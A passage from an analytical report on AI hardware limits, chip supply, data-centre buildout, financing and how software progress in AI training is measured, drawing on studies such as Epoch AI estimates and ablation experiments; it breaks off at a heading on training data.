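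But these limits apply only to a single tightly connected run. Experiments and copies of a finished model can run on separate groups of chips. Much of post-training also splits up easily. Beam's post-training included over 100 million attempts at tasks, spread over 10,500 chips and four weeks. Developers who put more of their compute into such work will reach these limits later.

### Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic

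In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double, compared with 1.43 years for 16-bit computing speed and 1.67 years for 32-bit speed. The ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth therefore grew by about 32% a year, so a job has to do more arithmetic per byte of data it moves to keep a new chip busy. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) found the same pattern over 20 years, with the peak speed of server hardware rising 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold.

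The gap is about as wide per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.8% a year, compared with 41% for 16-bit arithmetic speed. Over a decade, those rates would give 31 times as much arithmetic per dollar but only twice as much bandwidth. Forecasts of the cost of running AI based on the price of peak FLOP/s could therefore be far too optimistic.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price of HBM bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of bandwidth from ordinary memory fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Geometry also limits bandwidth, because the connections to memory run along the edge of the processor,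 and doubling a chip's area lengthens its edge by only 41%.

Recently, however, the world's capacity to run AI agents has been growing faster than its computing capacity. The figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that useful work per unit of peak speed rose by about three-quarters in a year. Newer systems link more chips together with faster connections, which may explain much of the gain. Peak speed is a poor guide to useful work, which can grow faster or slower than peak speed does, so a forecast of inference costs should start from measured performance where it exists.

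### How efficient can chips get?

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling limits how fast it can run. The usual measure of energy efficiency is FLOP/s per watt, or FLOP per joule. AI Impacts reports that computers' performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, and that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.5 years by 2015.

AI chips have done better than that. For each year's fastest Nvidia GPU, 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates a doubling time of two years for leading chips from several companies. Efficiency hasn't kept up with speed, though, so the top GPU's power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Memory bandwidth per watt improved more slowly, doubling every 3.9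 years.

Moving data uses much more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for reading one bit from memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it.

Smaller transistors use less energy, but they are getting harder to make. The H100 has one transistor per square of about 100 by 100 nanometres. Ho and colleagues draw on theoretical estimates that imply transistors could eventually be between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected far less shrinkage, with the spacing between transistor gates falling only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

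Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing with ordinary, irreversible circuits. Erasing one bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses roughly 250 million times as much energy on a single 16-bit operation, so other limits matter long before this one.

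Ho and colleagues tried to estimate those other limits for CMOS, the technology behind almost all of today's chips. They added up the two main costs:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The first part of the estimate is the energy used to switch transistors. Reliable switching takes more than the Landauer minimum, so the estimate allows between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and between 30 and 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation. The second part is the energy used to charge the wires between transistors, which is about four times as large at the middle of the ranges. Engineers have barely reduced the capacitance of wires since 2007. They can save energy by lowering the voltage, but below about 0.2 volts, leaking current starts to cancel the savings.

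Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, this is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The estimate also errs on the high side, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and ignores the energy used to move data to and from memory.

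Chips have already made some of this improvement. The most efficient chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which run to 2025, does 2.5 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. That leaves room to improve efficiency by a factor of about 116. The table shows how many years this would last at different rates of progress, with results for one standard deviation either way.

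| Doubling time for efficiency | Low limit (23-fold) | Central limit (116-fold) | High limit (580-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years (Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPUs, 16-bit) | 7 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| 2 years (Epoch AI, leading chips) | 9 years | 14 years | 18 years |
| 2.7 years (GPUs in 32-bit, cited by Ho and colleagues) | 12 years | 19 years | 25 years |

On the central estimate, efficiency would stop improving between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s. Progress would probably slow well before then, as each further gain became harder.

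The price of computing could keep falling for longer. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the chip were free, computing would cost one-eleventh as much. If it were also 207 times as energy-efficient, the total reduction in cost would be about 2,300-fold. At today's rate of 49% a year, price-performance would take 19 years from 2023 to improve that much. Energy costs alone therefore don't rule out that trend continuing until the early 2040s, if electricity prices stay flat. Heat and the difficulty of making better chips could still end it sooner.

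### Which routes past the limits are credible?

Better packaging is the most certain source of improvement because it is already in use. The machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once (*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, 2025), and the H100 takes up 814. Nvidia's Blackwell chips get around this limit by joining two pieces of silicon to work as one. This gives more computing per package but also uses more silicon and power. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider both packaging and lower precision short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns, and they doubt that recent growth rates will last.

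Packaging could help memory more. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, propose stacking processors directly under or over memory, so that connections can run through the whole surface instead of along the edge. One version keeps HBM's bandwidth but uses a third to half of the power. Stacks are hard to cool, but text generation needs so little arithmetic that the processor can run slowly and produce less heat. They also propose stacking flash memory, which would hold about ten times as much as HBM at similar bandwidth. Flash wears out when rewritten and is slow to start reading, so it would suit a finished model's weights but not the changing record of a conversation.

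Specialised chips can also make better use of each dollar, but only for the work they suit. *SPAD* (2025) proposes one chip for reading prompts and another for generating text. In simulations, the text-generation chip became slower than an H100 once the batch size reached 256, because large batches need more arithmetic. Groq specialised further, with a chip that keeps data in fast memory on the processor itself. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts its bandwidth at roughly 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times the H100's. But each chip holds only hundreds of megabytes, so the Llama model would need around a thousand or more. Ma and Patterson report that both Groq and Cerebras, which uses a similar approach, later had to add external memory.

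Lower precision helps with memory as well as arithmetic, because shorter numbers use fewer bytes. Storing weights in 8 bits while calculating in 16 bits halves the batch size needed to keep a chip busy. However, some developers already use 4 bits, which leaves little room for further gains.

Only new kinds of device could get past the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, and their estimate excludes several of these by definition. Reversible circuits would recover the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat, so in principle they could use less energy than the Landauer limit. But they would require a thorough redesign of today's circuits, so a forecast for the next ten years shouldn't count on them. Other devices would compute with light or continuous signals, or do the arithmetic inside the memory. Computing in memory is the furthest along, with products from Samsung and SK Hynix,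 and it offers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But Ma and Patterson found it too hard to program for large models, because the software must divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. They prefer to put the processor on a separate chip close to the memory, which gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces up to 1,000 times larger.

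## How much computing power is being built, and how long can growth last?

Leading developers have increased their training compute mostly by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5-fold a year and its cost about 3.5-fold, which implies that the compute each dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year. This last figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute is 4-fold to 6-fold. Even if the cost figure were exact, that interval would put growth in compute per dollar anywhere from 1.1-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

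Developers have spent the extra money on more chips and longer training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes most of the growth in training compute to larger clusters, which by then had more than 100,000 chips and hardware that cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that training runs for notable models have become about 20% longer each year since 2010.

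Researchers can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed, those chips would have done 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another method, multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two estimates agree if utilisation was about 39%. The run took about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $55 million at $2 per chip-hour.

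Both methods need details that leading developers now rarely publish, and Epoch AI has had little data on their models since early 2025. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 25 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the record grew about fourfold a year over that period.

### How much is being built?

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training runs have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. Where a company reports only revenue, it divides that revenue by an estimated average chip price. It then converts each chip into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100.

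On this measure, the capacity sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments of Google's chips show no such lull. According to Epoch AI, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

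Better chips explain more of the growth in the supply of computing power than of the growth in training runs. Capital spending at five big technology companies has been growing about 70% a year, and chip price-performance has been improving 49% a year. Together, these rates imply that supply grows 2.5-fold a year, with better chips accounting for over 40% of that growth when measured in orders of magnitude. Training runs have grown faster than supply because the leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips.

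The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 25% utilisation, it could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, six times the computation used to train Grok 4. The record capacity in September 2024 was 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI found that it doubled about every seven months after that. The record for electrical power took ten months to double, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grew more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt.

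Current plans point to slower growth in the record for computing power at a single site. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, the record would take at least ten months to double. A site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so most sites that could surpass these two by January 2028 should already be under construction. Some may be missing from Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

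Developers' spending is growing faster than supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported.

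Some of this money goes toward higher prices. GPU rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic even agreed to pay a direct competitor, SpaceXAI, up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, its older site, and part of Colossus 2.

### How long can developers outgrow supply?

A developer whose compute grows faster than the world's will eventually run out of chips to buy or rent. Suppose it uses 5% of the world's supply, its use grows 5-fold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold. Its share then doubles every year:

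share after t years = 5% × (5 ÷ 2.5)ᵗ

The share reaches 100% when 2ᵗ = 20, which takes about 4.3 years.

The largest developers are already well past 5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI.

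OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix in each year and the power that each kind of server draws. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill came to 1.64 million, close to the main one. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, however, was only 42% of OpenAI's.

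Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used about half.

The table repeats the calculation with these figures, assuming 16 million chips are running. The last column uses growth rates from 2025, when OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold and the world's stock grew about 3-fold.

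| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | Years to 100% (use 5-fold, supply 2.5-fold) | Years to 100% (use 4-fold, supply 3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| All five | 38% | 1.4 | 3.3 |

If all five kept growing this fast, they would be using the entire chip supply by some point between mid-2027 and spring 2029. In practice, growth would slow before then, because other companies would bid against the leading developers for the remaining chips, which they need for recommending videos, generating images and running openly available models. This calculation also treats supply as fixed in advance, but high prices encourage manufacturers to build more.

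It also treats a developer's total compute and its largest training run as the same thing. The 5-fold trend is for training runs, which can grow faster than total compute by using a larger share of it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024. Research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so final runs may use only about 5% of the total. Raising that share to 50% would allow a one-time tenfold increase, enough for training runs to keep growing 5-fold a year for another 3.3 years while total compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

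Developers have been reluctant to do this, because experiments and customers need the same chips. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which would have been "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI relied more on post-training for GPT-5 instead. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

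### Which parts of a chip are scarce?

An AI chip needs an advanced logic chip to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed it data, and packaging to join the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic chips and does most of the packaging, placing logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The estimates Epoch AI uses imply that TSMC's monthly packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025.

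As the packaging shortage eased, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM.

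Logic chips have been easier to get than HBM because phones and PCs use them too. The four companies took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other buyers, whereas for more HBM they have to wait for new factories. But they can't rely on outbidding phone makers for long. If AI's use of advanced logic grew 70% a year, in step with capital spending, and total production stayed flat, AI would need all of it by about 2029. New factories would push that date back.

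### Electricity and construction

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. Even if electricity made up all the operating costs and its price doubled, building the data centre and running it for five years would cost only about a tenth more.

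Getting enough power in one place is harder. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study, though developers could add large amounts of gas or solar power in three to five years. So far this hasn't stopped sites from growing. The largest in spring 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts. If the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 10 gigawatts around the start of 2029. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a single location unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts by 2030.

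Developers can get around local limits by using several sites. Splitting a single training run this way is hardest, but according to the 2024 study, the links between data centres would be less of an obstacle than the power supply. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimate that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. That is a lot for one project but a small share of average US power generation, which was 477 gigawatts in 2023 by the study's figures.

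The two years it takes to build a site mainly delay growth. They don't by themselves cap how much companies build each year, because companies can build many sites at once. But today's decisions largely determine capacity in 2028, and companies can't add supply quickly if demand jumps. Some projects move faster. Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to about 280,000 H100-equivalents by October.

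### Can companies keep paying?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. Their capital spending has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends in June 2026 and found that the companies' combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

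All five companies are profitable, so they can borrow or sell shares to spend more. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion in equity. But the companies have little spare cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

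The best evidence that outside money is available is the funding of Anthropic's building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, which Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which a company created for the deal buys and leases to Anthropic. Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

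That seems right for the next year or two, but the argument depends on financial support from rich suppliers. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. Both companies profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the supported debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without support, though part of that gap is because the supported lenders also get repaid first. The deals don't show that investors would lend ten times as much, or that Broadcom and Google could guarantee it.

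The Information says instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, in an introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have much less cash than Google or Microsoft, so money could well be the main limit for them but not for the largest buyers.

In the long run, customers have to pay for this computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, slightly more than the roughly $90 billion a year they currently spend on compute. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, while analysts expected the big technology companies to spend about $730 billion on AI capital investments in 2026. Chips and buildings last for several years and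 also serve other businesses, so AI revenue needn't match investment each year, but it must keep growing quickly to justify investment on this scale.

### The 2024 forecast, two years on

Epoch AI studied in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by then. It expected power to become the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. It thought the supply of training data and delays inside the computer would probably allow runs at least that large, though at the low end of its estimate, data would allow only 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

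Construction has so far gone at least as fast as the study assumed. The study expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and one had passed 1 gigawatt by spring 2026. Memory and packaging have caused more problems than power, though the study did identify them as the constraints on chip production at the time.

Training runs are also roughly on course to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That would be 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and getting there from mid-2025 would take growth of about 3-fold a year. By the study's figures, a run of that size would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, as many as six sites the size of Hyperion would hold.

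### Will growth slow before 2030?

The main argument for a slowdown is financial. Once the leading developers use most of the world's supply of computing power, their compute can grow only as fast as that supply. If price-performance improves 49% a year, quadrupling supply each year would require capital spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

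Financial analysts, by contrast, expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and then a nearly flat $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If chip purchases stay in the same proportion to this spending as in 2025, and price-performance grows 30–49% a year, the world's stock of compute would still rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to roughly 440–720 million at the end of 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need only 3–5% of the 2030 stock. But the stock's yearly growth would slow from nearly 3-fold in 2026 to about 1.5-fold or 1.6-fold in 2030.

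*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, reaches a similar figure. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress that would have taken six years would take 20 to 25. Annual growth would fall from 5-fold to between 1.5-fold and 1.7-fold, about what better chips could provide if spending stopped rising.

One reason to doubt a slowdown is that analysts have underestimated AI spending. The Next Web reports that their estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, so their forecast of flat spending after 2027 may also prove too low. Revenue growth also sped up in both 2025 and 2026, although You and Bye had thought it natural for growth to slow as the companies became larger. They suggest that coding agents may have become useful enough to produce a single burst of growth, or that each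 new level of ability may open up another market. There are some signs of slowing within 2026, as combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment and energy can all continue to the end of the decade. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Automated AI research could also change the trend, and might speed it up.

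Rapid growth looks secure through 2027, because companies have already ordered the chips and started the buildings. After that, a slowdown by about 2029 seems more likely than not. To avoid it, AI revenue would have to roughly triple each year for several more years, and You and Bye calculate that at that pace it would match the world economy in about six years. Even after a slowdown, developers would still have a large and growing stock of chips, and they could keep training new models on it without increasing their spending.

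## How is software progress measured, and can it be separated from hardware?

Software progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. It lets a developer train better models with the same chips. It comes from better algorithms, such as new network designs and training methods, and from better training data. Older papers often call all of this algorithmic progress, though strictly that term covers only the part due to algorithms.

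Researchers express software progress as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. For example, if the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is 5.

Effective compute is training compute (C) multiplied by a software efficiency factor (f), which is assumed to be the same for small and large models. If f grows with C, buying more chips also raises measured software efficiency, and forecasters will credit software with some of the improvement from extra compute.

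### Tracking the cheapest model

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at problems such as chess, factoring large numbers and simulating physics, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. Researchers could later measure software progress more directly in neural networks, because they could estimate how much compute went into training each one.

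The simplest method is to pick a test score and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 for AlexNet, a network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

The estimated rate of software progress depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated it at several levels. The compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of nearly 250,000-fold a year. Probably only a few recent networks reached 88%, so a single network that used unusually much or little compute could determine the estimate.

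### Fitting a formula to many models

Researchers can use more of the data by fitting a formula to models of many sizes and dates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Its formula predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year. Any improvement that size and data can't explain counts as software progress. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so it fell nearly threefold a year.

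*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses test scores instead of prediction error. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so the study combines 38 of them into a single scale of capability for 179 models. It then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises capability when the training method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). The study estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about six each year.

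That result depends on only twelve Llama models. The k from the Llama 2 generation gives an estimate of fourfold software progress a year, while the k from Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. A smaller k means that compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to software. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

Formulas like these can also mislead. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some have better methods than others, and that this affects how much data and compute they choose to use. If the developers with the best methods do smaller training runs, the dataset will contain small runs with surprisingly good results, and the formula will underestimate the effect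 of scale and overestimate software progress. If those developers do the largest runs, the formula will underestimate software progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 93% or as 16.5%.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate was too high. The exponent that measures how much extra data helps was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. Taken at face value, this gap means the study overstated the growth rate ninefold, and compute requirements halved every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill offers this only as a rough first estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

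A direct check suggests that a ninefold correction is too large. The check uses pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year. If the compute needed had halved only every six years, it would have fallen little more than twofold over the whole period.

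### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because researchers choose both the method and the amount of compute. In an ablation experiment, they take a modern model, swap one innovation for its older equivalent, and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error.

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to find the sources of the 2024 study's 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. Most innovations helped only a little. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a steady range gave a 1.87-fold gain. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, gave 1.67. A newer way of marking word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate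 schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, made less than a 5% difference.

The innovations' combined effect was also smaller than their separate effects suggested. When the researchers reversed four of them at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, though multiplying the separate effects predicted 3.55 times. Testing one old component in a modern network may exaggerate how much that component has improved, because the rest of the network may not suit it. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T.

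The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard for language before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach the error level used for the ablations. Together, all the changes tested, including the new architecture, therefore reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold at this small scale.

The gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers was scale-dependent, meaning it was larger in bigger models. The team trained a series of LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a line to each series. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a lower error level, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the lines to 2017 training budgets gave an advantage of about 77-fold. A Transformer without the later innovations improved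 with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, so those innovations were roughly scale-independent, giving about the same gain at every size.

The other scale-dependent change the paper identifies is a switch between two rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Researchers at OpenAI published the first rule in 2020, and it is named after the lead author, Kaplan. A 2022 DeepMind study, known for its model Chinchilla, found that developers should instead increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The Kaplan rule puts too much compute into model size, and the amount wasted grows with the budget. This part of the paper is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then switched, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

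At 2023 training budgets, the latest version of the paper estimates the gain at 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla's rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%. The 2024 study's estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger than this total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

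The extrapolation covers a roughly 60,000-fold increase in compute, from about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens) to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. With the lines held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. An earlier version of the paper extended the lines to 10²³ FLOP, which gave a gain of over 20,000-fold.

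The 88% share is more robust than the total. In all of the paper's checks of this kind, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. The share may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues took a 2-fold gain from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that estimate this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, and both find that it grows with compute. The share could also be too high, because researchers have spent far more effort on scaling Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better.

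### How more compute can look like better software

To see how this distorts measurements, suppose an old method and a new one both score 10 on a test when trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points with the old method and 3 with the new one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10 | 10²⁰ | 1 |
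| 10²² | 16 | 10²³ | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 22 | 10²⁶ | 100 |

Suppose developers adopt the new method once and then invent nothing more. If their training compute grows fivefold a year, they move down one row of the table about every 2.9 years, and the gain over the old method rises tenfold each time. Measured against the old method, software appears to improve 2.2-fold a year, even though developers are only buying more compute. This apparent progress stops as soon as compute stops growing.

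The slopes Gundlach and colleagues measured differ by a little less than those in this example. They calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers would seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but would show no progress compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold. Both figures are correct, but anyone estimating what better software will add to today's models should compare new methods with today's methods, not with those of 2012.

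The formulas in the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can't detect this effect because they assume that a gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this and says there was too little data to test the assumption. Tracking the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed score is less affected, because that amount falls over time instead of rising.

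### Better data

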